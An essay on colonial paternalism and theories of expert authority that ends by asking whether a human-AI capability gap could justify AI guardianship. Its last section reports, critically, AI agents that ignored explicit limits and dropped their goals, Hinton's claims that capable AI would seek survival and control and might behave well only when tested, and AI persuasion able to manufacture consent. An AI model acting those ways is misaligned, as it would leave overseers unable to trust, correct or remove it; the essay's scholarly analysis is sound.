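Mannoni thought that colonies attracted people who already had something wrong with them. In *The Intimate Enemy* (1983), Ashis Nandy argued that ruling a colony also damaged healthy people. In his view, governing India changed Britain by rewarding toughness and control as manly and making tenderness and reflection seem womanly or childish. It also let ambitious men from the lower classes become masters abroad instead of challenging their own masters at home. Nandy used the novelist E. M. Forster's phrase "the undeveloped heart" for the resulting difficulty in empathizing, which cut the British off from one another as well as from Indians.

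Nandy's evidence came mostly from biography and literature. Kipling spent his first years happily in Bombay, where he spoke Hindustani with the servants. When he was five, his parents left him in England with a woman who bullied him. Nandy thinks Kipling grew up to reject the Indian part of himself and side with authority, and that this shaped his writing about empire. In "Shooting an Elephant" (1936), George Orwell, a former colonial policeman in Burma, described how he killed an elephant he wanted to spare, because a crowd of Burmese expected him to. He had to act the part of a decisive ruler, and felt less free than the people watching.

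These stories show how an empire could harm the people who ran it, but not how often it did. Many British children had miserable childhoods and did not grow up to write in favour of empire, and harsh boarding schools or factory discipline might have hardened the British even if Britain had never ruled India. Nandy would need to compare Britain with a similar country that had no colonies, or colonial officials with their brothers who stayed at home.

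There is clinical evidence of a more extreme kind of harm. *Fanon and Mannoni on Colonialism's Psychic Violence* (Lane, 2023) describes how Fanon, as head of a psychiatric hospital at Blida-Joinville in Algeria, treated French officers as well as Algerians during the war of independence. Some of these officers had orders to torture members of the liberation movement that Fanon secretly supported. In *The Wretched of the Earth*, Fanon described a police inspector who had begun to beat his wife and small children. The man knew that his work was the cause but did not intend to give it up, and he asked Fanon to help him go on torturing people without remorse. This case is good evidence that torture can damage the torturer, but it is little evidence about Schweitzer or a kindly district officer, whose authority may have harmed them much less.

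### Experiments on how people see those they help

Mannoni, Fanon and Nandy relied on clinical experience, dreams and books. Psychologists have since tested the narrower questions of whether people still associate certain adults with children and whether this affects how they choose to help those adults.

Saminaden, Loughnan and Haslam (2010), in *Afterimages of savages*, used tasks that measure associations without asking about them directly. In the go/no-go version, which Loughnan and Haslam (2007) used in *Animals and androids*, people respond to items from two categories and ignore everything else. They do this more accurately when they already associate the two categories. *Afterimages of savages* found that participants linked traditional peoples with animals and with children more readily than they did people from modern industrialized societies. Participants also credited traditional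 peoples with fewer uniquely human qualities.

The old comparison therefore seems to have lasted longer than recapitulation theory, which had once made it look scientific. But a person can know a stereotype well enough to respond to it quickly without believing it, and an association with children may involve affection as well as contempt. The finding does not show that any participant would want to govern the people concerned.

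*Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself* (Schroeder, Waytz and Epley, 2017) reports nine experiments comparing help that leaves the choice to recipients, such as cash, with help that makes the choice for them, such as food. In one experiment, 202 American adults read about a poor African country under an invented name. Half read that 14 percent of its people were illiterate and half that 86 percent were literate, along with other figures presented in the same two ways. Readers of the flattering version thought the people would spend money more wisely. They also favoured the cash charity slightly more, by about three cents, when they divided a 25-cent bonus between themselves, a charity that gives cash and one that gives goods.

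In another experiment, 518 visitors to a Chicago museum voted on which of two charities should receive $1,000. Forty-six percent chose the charity that gives cash after hearing the recipients described as ambitious entrepreneurs, compared with 37 percent after hearing them described as starving and resigned. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may also have suggested different needs, since an entrepreneur can use cash to start a business while a starving person needs food at once. The result was only just statistically significant, as was the difference in donations in the earlier experiment.

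Several of the experiments asked people to choose rules for themselves and for others. In one, 288 people who worked in large organizations chose a stricter or looser policy on each of six subjects. One choice was between a compulsory dress code and a list of suggested clothes. Those choosing for themselves picked an average of 1.69 strict policies, compared with 2.33 among those choosing for an employee in another division and 3.89 among those choosing for a schoolchild. The average for the other employee was thus about 29 percent of the way from the average for oneself to the average for a child. The figure was 16 percent when 150 students at the University of Chicago made similar choices for themselves, for students at another local university and for schoolchildren.

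These participants were mostly judging people much like themselves, so some of this tendency can arise without colonial rule or racial difference. Its cause is less certain. The experimenters expected people to choose strict rules for others because they thought others less capable than themselves. Participants did rate themselves as more capable, but in two of the four experiments of this kind, the ratings did not reliably explain their choices. People may also want strict rules for others because they do not have to live under those rules.

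The last experiment bears most directly on colonial rule because it reversed the order of events, testing how the form of aid affected views of the people who received it. The researchers told 210 people about two refugee families, one from South Sudan and one from Cameroon. A United Nations agency had given one family cash and bought food and shelter for the other, and the researchers varied which family received which. Participants rated the family that received goods as less mentally capable, at 4.58 on average compared with 5.13 for the family that received cash, though neither family had done anything to earn a lower rating. The difference was moderate, and much clearer than the results on donations.

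Participants had some excuse for this inference, because they had read that a member of the agency's staff had assessed each family and decided which kind of aid would work best. They could suppose that he knew something about the families. Newspaper readers in London or Brisbane could make the same inference about a colonial government. If officials held back a stockman's wages for his own protection, readers could presume that the officials had grounds for thinking he could not manage money. The policy could then look like evidence for the belief behind it, even if the stockman never changed.

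None of these experiments measured whether people who are treated like children begin to act like them, as Fanon thought he saw happen in the clinics. As a simple check, he made a point of speaking to Arab patients in ordinary French, and he reported that they always understood him and answered as well as they could. This was only one doctor's experience, but any of his colleagues could have tried the same thing.

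## Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

Officials who talked down to the people they governed often misjudged them, but an official could still be right that he knew more than his subjects about stopping cholera, building bridges or managing a public debt. Defenders of empire usually assumed that such knowledge entitled him to govern. Whether it does is a much older question than modern colonialism, because in any country some people know far more about government than others.

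### Plato's navigator and Dahl's guardians

In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship. The shipowner, who represents the people, is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the owner or get him drunk, take over the ship and feast on its stores. A true navigator has to study the seasons, the stars and the winds, and the sailors dismiss him as a useless stargazer. Plato thought cities treated philosophers the same way, and that philosophers should rule.

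Plato's comparison of ruling to navigating a ship shows why skill matters. But the British philosopher Renford Bambrough objected in 1956 that a navigator knows how to reach a port, while the owner tells him which port to make for. Much of politics is a dispute about which goals to pursue. Plato would have answered that philosophers know what is good, and so also know the best goals. The comparison doesn't support this answer, since navigators do not claim to know where the owner ought to travel.

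In *Democracy and its critics*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1989) calls rule by people who know better "guardianship" and criticizes the idea. In an essay drawn from his work on nuclear weapons, he says guardians would need to know what the public good is and how to achieve it, and have the capacity and the will to pursue it. A person can have some of these qualities without the others. An expert on missiles, for example, may know how likely a strategy is to prevent a war without knowing how many lives it would be right to risk.

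Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, attributes three arguments against guardianship to Dahl: ordinary people are no less competent than any elite to judge moral questions; an elite that did know the moral truth would not act on it unless the people controlled it; and only the people can decide who belongs to the elite. Shaveko replies that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others, and so doubts the moral case for universal suffrage. The premise is plainly true, but it does not show how to identify these people. Dahl's third argument leaves that decision to the people, whereas the guardians in the colonies had chosen themselves.

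### Brennan's case against incompetent rule

The American philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power, not that knowledge gives anyone a right to it. If a jury convicts a man of murder without listening to the evidence, or because it dislikes his religion, he can object that nobody should enforce the verdict. Brennan thinks citizens can object in the same way to decisions an electorate makes out of ignorance or prejudice, because the state enforces those decisions on people who cannot avoid them.

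Brennan therefore wants countries to experiment with epistocracy, the American philosopher David Estlund's term for rule by those who know (*Democratic Authority*, 2007). A country might, for example, require voters to pass a test of basic political knowledge, or give extra votes to people who pass. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill had proposed extra votes for the educated, though not so many that they could outvote everybody else. He also accepted a government of India in which Indians had no vote.

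Critics cannot dismiss epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, simply as paternalism, because a vote helps decide what happens to other people. Estlund (2019) makes this point in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, although he defends democracy. He argues that citizens of a democracy rule one another, so a person has a weaker claim to a share of that power than to control over her own life.

Brennan's principle applies to every ruler, so a defender of empire who used it to argue that foreign rule protected peasants from incompetent princes would also have to apply it to the British officials who mistook Bengal's rent collectors for a landed gentry. The principle also gives no reason to sort people by nationality. Some Indians would have passed a fair test of political knowledge in British India and some Englishmen would have failed it, and those who passed would have had to govern together.

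### The expert and the boss

Estlund calls the move from "I know best" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He agrees that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which. But by authority he means a moral power to require people to do things by commanding them. Showing that an order is wise does not show that anyone has this power. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

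An expert could try to fill the gap by adding the premise that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund tests this premise on religion. If it were true, people could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholics were correct. If Catholics were powerful enough, they wouldn't even have to ask anyone else.

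In place of this premise, Estlund proposes that nobody has authority without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. He disqualifies crazy or vicious views, and says that objections from people who think their own race has a right to rule others don't count. But he doesn't disqualify views for being mistaken, so even if the Pope knows God's will, an atheist's objection to laws drawn from Catholic doctrine still counts. Similarly, even if educated people would govern better, someone could reasonably suspect that the educated share a bias nobody has thought to check for, and that it outweighs the benefit of their education.

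Colonial governments would have had great trouble meeting this requirement. An Indian merchant in 1850 needed only a reasonable doubt that the East India Company's officials were experts on what was good for India, not proof that they were ignorant. He had grounds for doubt because the officials answered to London and the Company paid its shareholders out of Indian revenue.

In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006), Caplan replies that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". He adds that Estlund's requirement comes very close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The first point is fair against anyone who relies on numbers alone, which Estlund does not. Estlund notes that tossing a coin would give all citizens an equal chance of affecting the result, since each would have zero chance, yet nobody would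 accept laws made that way. He concludes that a democracy, like a jury, has to do better than chance but need not do as well as the best expert.

The charge of circularity is harder to answer, because much depends on which views count as qualified. *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011) mentions that the philosopher David Copp calls a key feature of Estlund's requirement a stipulation. Hall, in a thesis on political authority, argues that a system could meet the requirement by reducing the power of the ignorant. This is close to Brennan's position and has some appeal, since people may agree more easily on who is plainly ignorant than on who is wise. Such a system would still leave power with the better-informed citizens of the same country.

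A defender of empire can avoid Estlund's requirement more directly, by denying that the colonized people are competent and arguing that their objections therefore do not count. He could avoid Parry's right to refuse a benefit in the same way. Estlund therefore needs an account of how competent people must be for their objections to count.

### When obeying helps people act on their own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that superior knowledge can create authority. His normal justification thesis, proposed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is that one person normally has authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons he already has by obeying than by trying to work them out himself. A captain entering a strange harbour has good reason not to run aground, and he is more likely to avoid it by obeying the local pilot than by reading the water himself. The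 thesis is part of what Raz calls, in *The Problem of Authority*, the service conception, which treats authority as a service to the people under it.

The thesis supports much less authority than a foreign ruler needs, because it applies to one person and one subject at a time. Raz remarked that a government may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs, or over a villager on how to navigate the river he has lived beside all his life. During an outbreak of plague, a colonial medical officer might have authority over most of a town but not over a local doctor who understood the disease as well as he did. The officer would have no authority over how anyone divided an inheritance. A ruler's orders must also serve reasons that apply to the people who obey them. If officials tell an Egyptian farmer to grow cotton because English mills are short of it, he has no reason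 of his own to obey unless cotton also suits him.

Raz added an independence condition, under which authority is justified only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker with an excellent record still has no authority to choose a woman's husband, because she should make that choice herself, even if she chooses badly.

It is less obvious that a people's form of government belongs among such matters. Stilz and Renzo gave reasons to think it does, based on people's interest in making their institutions together. But Raz's condition requires weighing the importance of deciding for oneself against the benefit of a better decision, and in a famine most people would probably rather have grain than decide for themselves how to distribute it. If an outsider could distribute it much better than anyone else, he might have authority over the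 grain while the famine lasted. That would not give him authority over the schools, or over who governs after the famine.

Some critics think Raz concedes too much to experts. According to *Political Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz does not distinguish clearly enough between expertise and authority. The article itself argues that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody's expertise is robust enough.

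*Authority and Expertise* defends a narrower role for experts. On its account, an expert has authority only to make up for unreliability or a similar failing in the person who obeys, and only if obeying does not expose that person to much the same problem again. Suppose villagers waste water because they do not understand hydraulics, and officials order them to obey a foreign engineer who does not understand their soil. The engineer lacks authority on this view, because obeying him exposes the villagers to his ignorance in place of their own.

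Another objection, made in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, is that the normal justification thesis does not capture when a democratic government is legitimate. If an elected government and a foreign one gave equally useful orders, the thesis would seem to treat them alike, although only the elected one would owe its position to the people it governed. The independence condition may explain part of this difference, but only if choosing one's rulers is among the matters that people should decide for themselves.

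### Technical knowledge and knowledge of what people value

Suppose a foreign veterinary officer knows that the pasture in a valley can support 5,000 cattle and that the people there keep 8,000. He correctly predicts that the grass will fail within ten years. The herders would be foolish to ignore this technical knowledge, but it isn't enough to settle whether they should reduce their herds. They may need cattle to arrange marriages and survive droughts, and somebody has to decide how much of these benefits to give up for better grass.

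The officer could learn much about what the herders value by asking them. If they disagree among themselves, though, they have no settled answer to give him, and they may change their minds as they argue. Mill's warning that foreign rulers do not feel with the people applies more to the herders' values than to the grass, which the officer can measure.

Plato's and Dahl's guardians need both technical knowledge and knowledge of what is worth pursuing. Brennan relies mainly on technical and factual knowledge, because his main complaint is that voters do not know what governments do or what their policies cause. Raz's thesis requires a ruler to understand what people value, because many of the reasons the ruler is meant to help them follow come from their own goals. Colonial governments had their best claim to superior knowledge in engineering and medicine, where advice would usually have been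 enough. Estlund's objection applies to both kinds of knowledge, because knowing what people should value does not make someone their ruler any more than technical knowledge does.

Outsiders did sometimes know better than local rulers on a moral question, as when officials wanted to abolish slavery and slaveholders defended it as a custom. But the slaves did not need a European to tell them that slavery was unjust. The case for freeing them depended on their rights, and it would have been just as strong if the officials had known less than the slaveholders about everything else.

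### Why the line should fall at adulthood

Schrag opens *The Child in the Moral Order* by describing adults and children as if they were two classes in a foreign society, the Namuh ("human" backwards). A visiting explorer finds that the upper class is stronger and more knowledgeable, and that it runs the lives of the lower class, sometimes harshly. Members of the upper class say that the others cannot choose what is best for themselves and will eventually go free, but the explorer sees this happen only once in two months. Schrag says that nearly every modern moral philosopher would condemn such a society, and then reveals that it is human society.

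Schrag asked why, if greater maturity licenses this treatment, the line should fall only between children and adults, and not also between ordinary adults and wiser ones. Governments already draw the second line in places, such as when they require adults to get a doctor's prescription for powerful drugs. Schrag imagined a more complicated world in which a few farsighted people could see that in twenty years most adults would deeply regret their choices about food or family size. Parents use the same reasoning when they keep a child in school.

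On the threshold view, a competent adult may manage her own affairs even if someone else would manage them better. Estlund accepts a threshold of this kind, and says that greater competence alone does not entitle one person to interfere with another who is already quite competent. A driving test sets a similar threshold. A woman who passes may drive, and a racing champion may not take the wheel from her just because he would drive much better. A six-year-old may not drive because she cannot control a car, which would be true even if there were no champions.

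Schrag saw a difficulty with a threshold of experience. If people below it are put under guardians because they might make disastrous choices, nothing guarantees that all adults have crossed it, or that they would cross it in a more complicated world. In 1979 the philosopher Daniel Wikler raised a similar problem, asking why ordinary adults may restrict people with mild intellectual disabilities if geniuses may not restrict ordinary adults. He suggested that the threshold depends on how difficult a society makes its tasks. Someone who understands contracts well enough to sign them gains little from being cleverer, but if contracts became much harder to understand, many people who are now competent would fall below the threshold.

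Wikler's suggestion makes the threshold less arbitrary, but it also allows a government to make people incompetent. Colonial governments often introduced land titles, taxes and courts that worked in a foreign language. A farmer who had managed his land well under the old rules could then seem to need a guardian, when he actually needed a translator and a lawyer, or a simpler law.

### When the gap above the threshold is very large

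The threshold view is easiest to accept when nobody is far above the threshold. Suppose competence is scored, and 70 is enough to govern oneself. A guardian who scores 90 may take charge of someone who scores 65, a gap of 25 points. But a ruler who scores 1,000 may not take charge of someone who scores 71, although the gap is about 37 times as large and he could presumably prevent far worse mistakes. If preventing mistakes justifies governing the person who scores 65, it is hard to see why preventing much worse ones does not justify governing the person who scores 71.

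Estlund supposes that people have a right against asymmetrical subjection, in which others have legal power over them that they do not have in return. Colonial officials are one of his examples. But he doubts that such a right could be absolute. If an unequal system would produce profoundly better and more just laws, he thinks defenders of equality have to explain why equality is worth the loss, though he leaves open whether they can.

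Schapiro justifies governing small children by their lack of a settled will, not by the mistakes that governing them prevents. An adult with a settled will does not lose it when someone much cleverer arrives, so the size of the gap in ability is irrelevant. A patient may refuse an operation however much more the surgeon knows about the tumour. Since children's wills settle gradually, the exact line between child and adult remains somewhat arbitrary, but a line drawn on this basis depends on the person who would be governed and not on how clever the guardian is.

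A large gap also makes the superior person's advice more valuable, and competent people can take advice. Passengers trust pilots without knowing how to fly because they can see that planes usually land safely. A ruler who scores 1,000 should be able to produce results that someone who scores 71 can recognize, and if he cannot, his subjects have some reason to doubt his score. Judging him by results works less well when they take fifty years to appear, but people can still compare his earlier predictions with what happened or ask rival experts to check his reasoning.

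Neither reply rules out all interference. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that an official could seize a man who was about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man did not want to fall into the river. An outsider who knows that a town's well is contaminated could close it before anyone has agreed. In both cases the interference serves what people already want, and it is justified only until somebody explains the danger to them. Mill thought that if the bridge was only risky, the man should be free to cross after hearing the warning. The outsider may close the well briefly, but to justify governing the town afterwards he would have to show that its people could not understand what was wrong with the water.

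## Whether a gap in ability between humans and AI revives the argument

Colonial officials claimed to be better than their subjects at managing life in general, but they never showed that they were. A general gap in ability between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) might be real. If an AI system is one day far better than any person at medicine, law and economics, a defender of guardianship could say that the childhood analogy was always sound and that colonizers were wrong only about the facts.

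### What AI could and could not do in 2026

The gap already seems to exist in some kinds of work. In September 2026, dozens of mathematicians from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, warned in a joint letter that AI had overtaken the most brilliant people in their field, according to Digi24's *„Nașul” IA crede că inteligența artificială dă deja semne de conștiință*. The letter is testimony, not a measurement, but they are well placed to judge.

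Experiments have compared how well AI and humans persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and one with AI raised it by about 21 pence.

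AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. So the experiments show that AI can produce many claims very quickly, which is a narrower ability than wisdom.

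AI has done worse at research that has no fixed target. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to an AI model and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and firmly rejected both. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When reviews by other AI tools pointed out faults, the agents mostly added caveats. They also left more than half of their main budget unspent and ignored explicit limits on length.

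Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. Newer models may not fail in the same ways, and Kirgis and colleagues were already planning to test them. But in 2026 AI could outargue world champions and still fail to recognize that its own project had reached a dead end.

### Hinton's mother and baby

The best-known comparison of humans with children in relation to AI comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". He called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

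Hinton expects any capable AI system that pursues goals to find it useful to stay alive and gain control, so he doubts that people can keep a much cleverer system in submission. A mother is far more capable than her baby, but its crying can determine what she does because her instincts push her to respond. Magdaleno (2026) reports in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* that in October 2026 Hinton extended the comparison to machines that can rewrite their own code. A mother might want to sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Hinton thinks AI should likewise not want to remove its own concern for people.

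Hinton's proposal gives AI no right to rule. The guardian's superior ability helps to justify his authority in the childhood analogy, but Hinton treats AI's superior ability as a danger, from which humans would be protected by the kind of influence a baby has over its mother. He has also questioned whether intelligence should decide who has more rights, remarking that people deny rights to chickens because they think themselves cleverer. If intelligence did decide this, humans would lose their claim to govern themselves as soon as they built something more intelligent.

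Still, a baby has only weak control over its mother. It can bring her to the cot, but it has no say in where the family lives or whether it gets vaccinated. According to one of Hinton's slides, quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, AI should want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". Schweitzer could have said the same about his African patients. Kant's objection to fatherly government applies here too, because the mother decides what happiness is. Hinton could answer that he is trying to prevent human extinction, which is much worse than rule by a kind despot. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", and it is more reasonable as a plan for survival than as an account of good government.

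Hinton also prefers mothers to assistants because "you can't fire your mother". Boran (2026) quotes this remark in a critical column, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*. Elouise Cobell was complaining when she said nearly the same thing about the federal government's control of Native Americans' money.

### Replies to Hinton

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants systems that can act only to achieve specific goals, within built-in guardrails. These would include empathy and subservience to humans, and many simple rules such as not running people over. LeCun made the two proposals sound more alike than they are, since Hinton thinks keeping machines permanently subservient will not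 work.

An older remark of LeCun's is a better challenge to Hinton. Dupré reports in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* that LeCun said most people have "no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves", and that political and military leaders often have smarter advisers. So a mother and baby are not the only model of a less capable party controlling a more capable one. But a finance minister's economists are only somewhat cleverer than the minister, who can compare their advice and dismiss them. A minister would be in a much weaker position with only one adviser who was vastly more capable and could not be replaced.

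The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran, who reports his objection, adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, which does not guarantee how it will behave when its incentives change. A reply to Thagard in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with him but argues that the problem goes beyond biochemistry, because simulated emotion is strategic. A system that is kind only to serve another goal has no reason to stay kind once that goal requires something else.

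Reliable care may not require hormones. A trustee who feels nothing for a child can still manage her money honestly, but a court oversees him, and a system much more capable than people might have no such oversight. People would have to be able to depend on its concern for them without a court, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no established method for ensuring this. Hinton has also described how an AI system that can tell when people are testing it may behave well only then, which would make its concern hard to check. He jokingly calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests.

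Boran also calls the proposal sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. She prefers governance and accountability. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li has asked instead for AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency". Li's reply raises the same issue as colonial guardianship, since even a baby with a perfect mother has very little agency.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that people who want AI to act on human values should learn from the parents, grandparents and preschool teachers who raise children. This reverses the comparison by making humans the caregivers, at least while they are training the system, so the comparison would give AI no authority over them.

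### The premises applied to AI

A defender of AI guardianship would have to claim that humans lack competence, that AI systems are fit guardians, and that their rule would bring humans to maturity and then end.

On the threshold view, competent adults stay competent however capable a machine becomes, so the gap in ability does not show that humans lack competence. A defender of the argument would have to show that AI makes people less able to manage. Wikler suggests that competence depends on how difficult a society makes its tasks, which offers a way to do this. If AI systems write contracts that nobody can follow or commit frauds that nobody can spot, many people who now cope well may no longer do so. But these people would need simpler contracts and an AI adviser of their own rather than a guardian.

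Abilities also vary from task to task and person to person. A mathematician may be worse than AI at mathematics and still be the best judge of whether she should move abroad for a job. If authority followed ability, it would pass between people and machines several times a day and change with every new model. Most of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found were failures of judgement, such as not knowing when to abandon a plan, and a ruler needs judgement at least as much as engineering skill. A defender of AI rule could fairly answer that the next model may have better judgement, so it would be unwise to rest the case against AI rule on the weaknesses of models in 2026.

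Even a very able AI system might be a bad guardian, because someone would probably own it. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* that Hinton says "short-term profits" drive research for the owners of AI companies. A company that sold guardianship would earn more the longer the guardianship lasted, so it would have the same reason to prolong it that a colonial power has to keep a profitable colony. It would also break the rule that a fiduciary may not profit from his position, unless its wards had freely agreed to the fee.

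The company could also change the guardian's conduct much faster than a colonial ministry could, because it can retrain one model and send it everywhere, while a ministry in London had to work through thousands of officials with their own opinions. The company might also benefit from changing what the wards want. A speech published by the University of Oxford (2026) describes "preference drift", in which people who never meant to watch cat videos end up watching them for half an hour. The speaker worried that something similar could happen in all areas of life as people consult chatbots about everything. If a guardian could shape what its wards want, it could easily report that they were satisfied.

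The promise that guardianship will end is the hardest part of the argument to apply to AI. Children grow up to be about as capable as their parents, but Hinton expects machines to understand things that human brains cannot, just as "rats will never understand prime numbers". Suppose thirty years of excellent teaching raise a man's score on a test of competence from 71 to 95, while his AI guardian improves from 1,000 to 5,000. He is further from freedom than when he started if he has to match the guardian, and he should never have been a ward if he only has to score 70. Neither standard justifies a period of guardianship that ends when he matures.

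A defender of AI rule could drop the promise of eventual self-rule and compare humans instead with the adults who Locke thought needed a guardian for life. But if every human failed a standard of competence, failing it would not show that anyone had an incapacity.

### Consent that a guardian can produce

A defender of rule by AI might give up the comparison with children and let people vote on whether to put AI in charge. The consent of competent adults would justify such rule much better than their supposed immaturity would. But consent is also meant to be a check on whoever rules, and an AI could produce the consent it needs if it persuades people better than human experts do.

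In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who had talked to different groups of human persuaders. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters oppose letting an AI system run their country's courts, and each of them talks to it the evening before a referendum. If the system changed minds at the rate found in the experiments and lost no supporters, support would rise from 40 to about 69. Under the same assumptions, human persuaders would raise it to between 54 and 60.

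Real voters would probably be harder to move. The participants were volunteers in online surveys discussing fairly ordinary policies, and some might have changed their answer after any conversation. The effect also faded. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the average shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But fading might matter less in a referendum, which takes place on a single day, or under a guardian that could talk to its wards daily.

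Voters could not easily protect themselves by ignoring falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Giving each side an equally capable AI system would help, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the systems could decide which positions the systems will argue for.

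Their results suggest that a country voting on AI's powers could limit AI to writing at human speed and length during the campaign, since AI lost its advantage over the best debaters under those limits. A later system might persuade in other ways, so the country should also vote again after a few years. People who discover that a system misled them can then take its powers back, provided they still have the means.

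### Advice, revocable delegation and rule

The strongest case for deferring to AI is that refusing to defer can cause harm. Suppose an AI system decides which patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and patients agree on what counts as a fair and successful allocation, and independent hospitals find that the system saves 200 more lives a year than the doctors' own decisions would. A committee that overruled the system just to keep humans in charge would be letting patients die for a principle the patients may not share. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers this kind of argument from outcomes the strongest for AI in government. It also fits Raz's view of authority, because people would better follow the reasons they already have if they deferred to the system.

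In this example, people have agreed on the goal, somebody other than the system counts the deaths, and the hospitals can stop using the system. Rost argues that such checks become harder to maintain as the gap in ability grows. Judging a system by its results requires a good measure of success. But if the system understands better than anyone else how the measure relates to people's values, people may have to rely on the system to tell them whether the measure is good.

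People can benefit from AI while keeping control by treating its output as advice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The court required warnings about the program's limitations and, as Rost describes the ruling, allowed the program to inform sentences but not to determine them. The caution was justified, since later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. But if a program were much better, a judge who knew that it was nearly always right, and that she was not, might stop forming her own view.

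*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) takes this worry further, arguing that people normally give their representatives authority on conditions, but that nobody would seem qualified to resist a judgement everyone considered superintelligent, so deference would become blind. It accepts using AI to help a community discover what it thinks, but opposes making the result binding. The worry is reasonable but overstated, because people can refuse advice they cannot refute, as patients sometimes do. The Oxford speech proposes an ideal for advisers, "Autonomy Preserving Intelligence Augmentation", modelled on well-conducted philosophical inquiry between people. Such an adviser would help the judge to reason as well as give her an answer.

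Advice is too slow for some tasks, so people may want to delegate the decision itself. Democracies already do this with central banks. Legislators can give a bank a clear mandate, such as a target for inflation, and leave interest rates to experts, whom they question in public and can eventually replace. Rost notes that weakness in one of these checks need not weaken the others. A bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see that prices are rising and replace the governor. Rost expects all the checks to weaken together when an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, because each check depends on the overseers' ability to judge how well the system is doing.

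Rost tested this idea on an imaginary AI authority that had a limited mandate, needed regular renewal and could be overridden by humans, and assumed it was at least trying to do its job. It still failed four of Rost's six requirements for good government. Better design might fix two of the failures, by stopping the authority's mandate from expanding and by keeping other institutions working if it broke down. The other two are harder to fix. People could not follow the reasons for its decisions even with full access to them, and they could not contest its power effectively.

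These results apply to a single system that outperforms people at nearly everything relevant to government. Rost acknowledges that several systems checking one another might do better. A rival company's system could audit the kidney allocations, for instance, although systems that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes. Many possible uses of AI are also much narrower than the authority Rost imagines.

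For those narrower uses, it matters more whether people can take the job back than how large the gap is. Rost requires that overseers be able to override the system with the abilities they have. Hospitals meet this requirement as long as they employ doctors who can still allocate kidneys themselves. If they let those doctors go, then ten years later they might still have the legal right to switch the system off but be unable to exercise it. Rost's historical example is Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC and resigned after sixteen days, once the emergency was over. He lived among people who expected him to resign and could punish him if he did not. An AI system might have no such reason to give up power, so people would need to be able to remove it without its cooperation.

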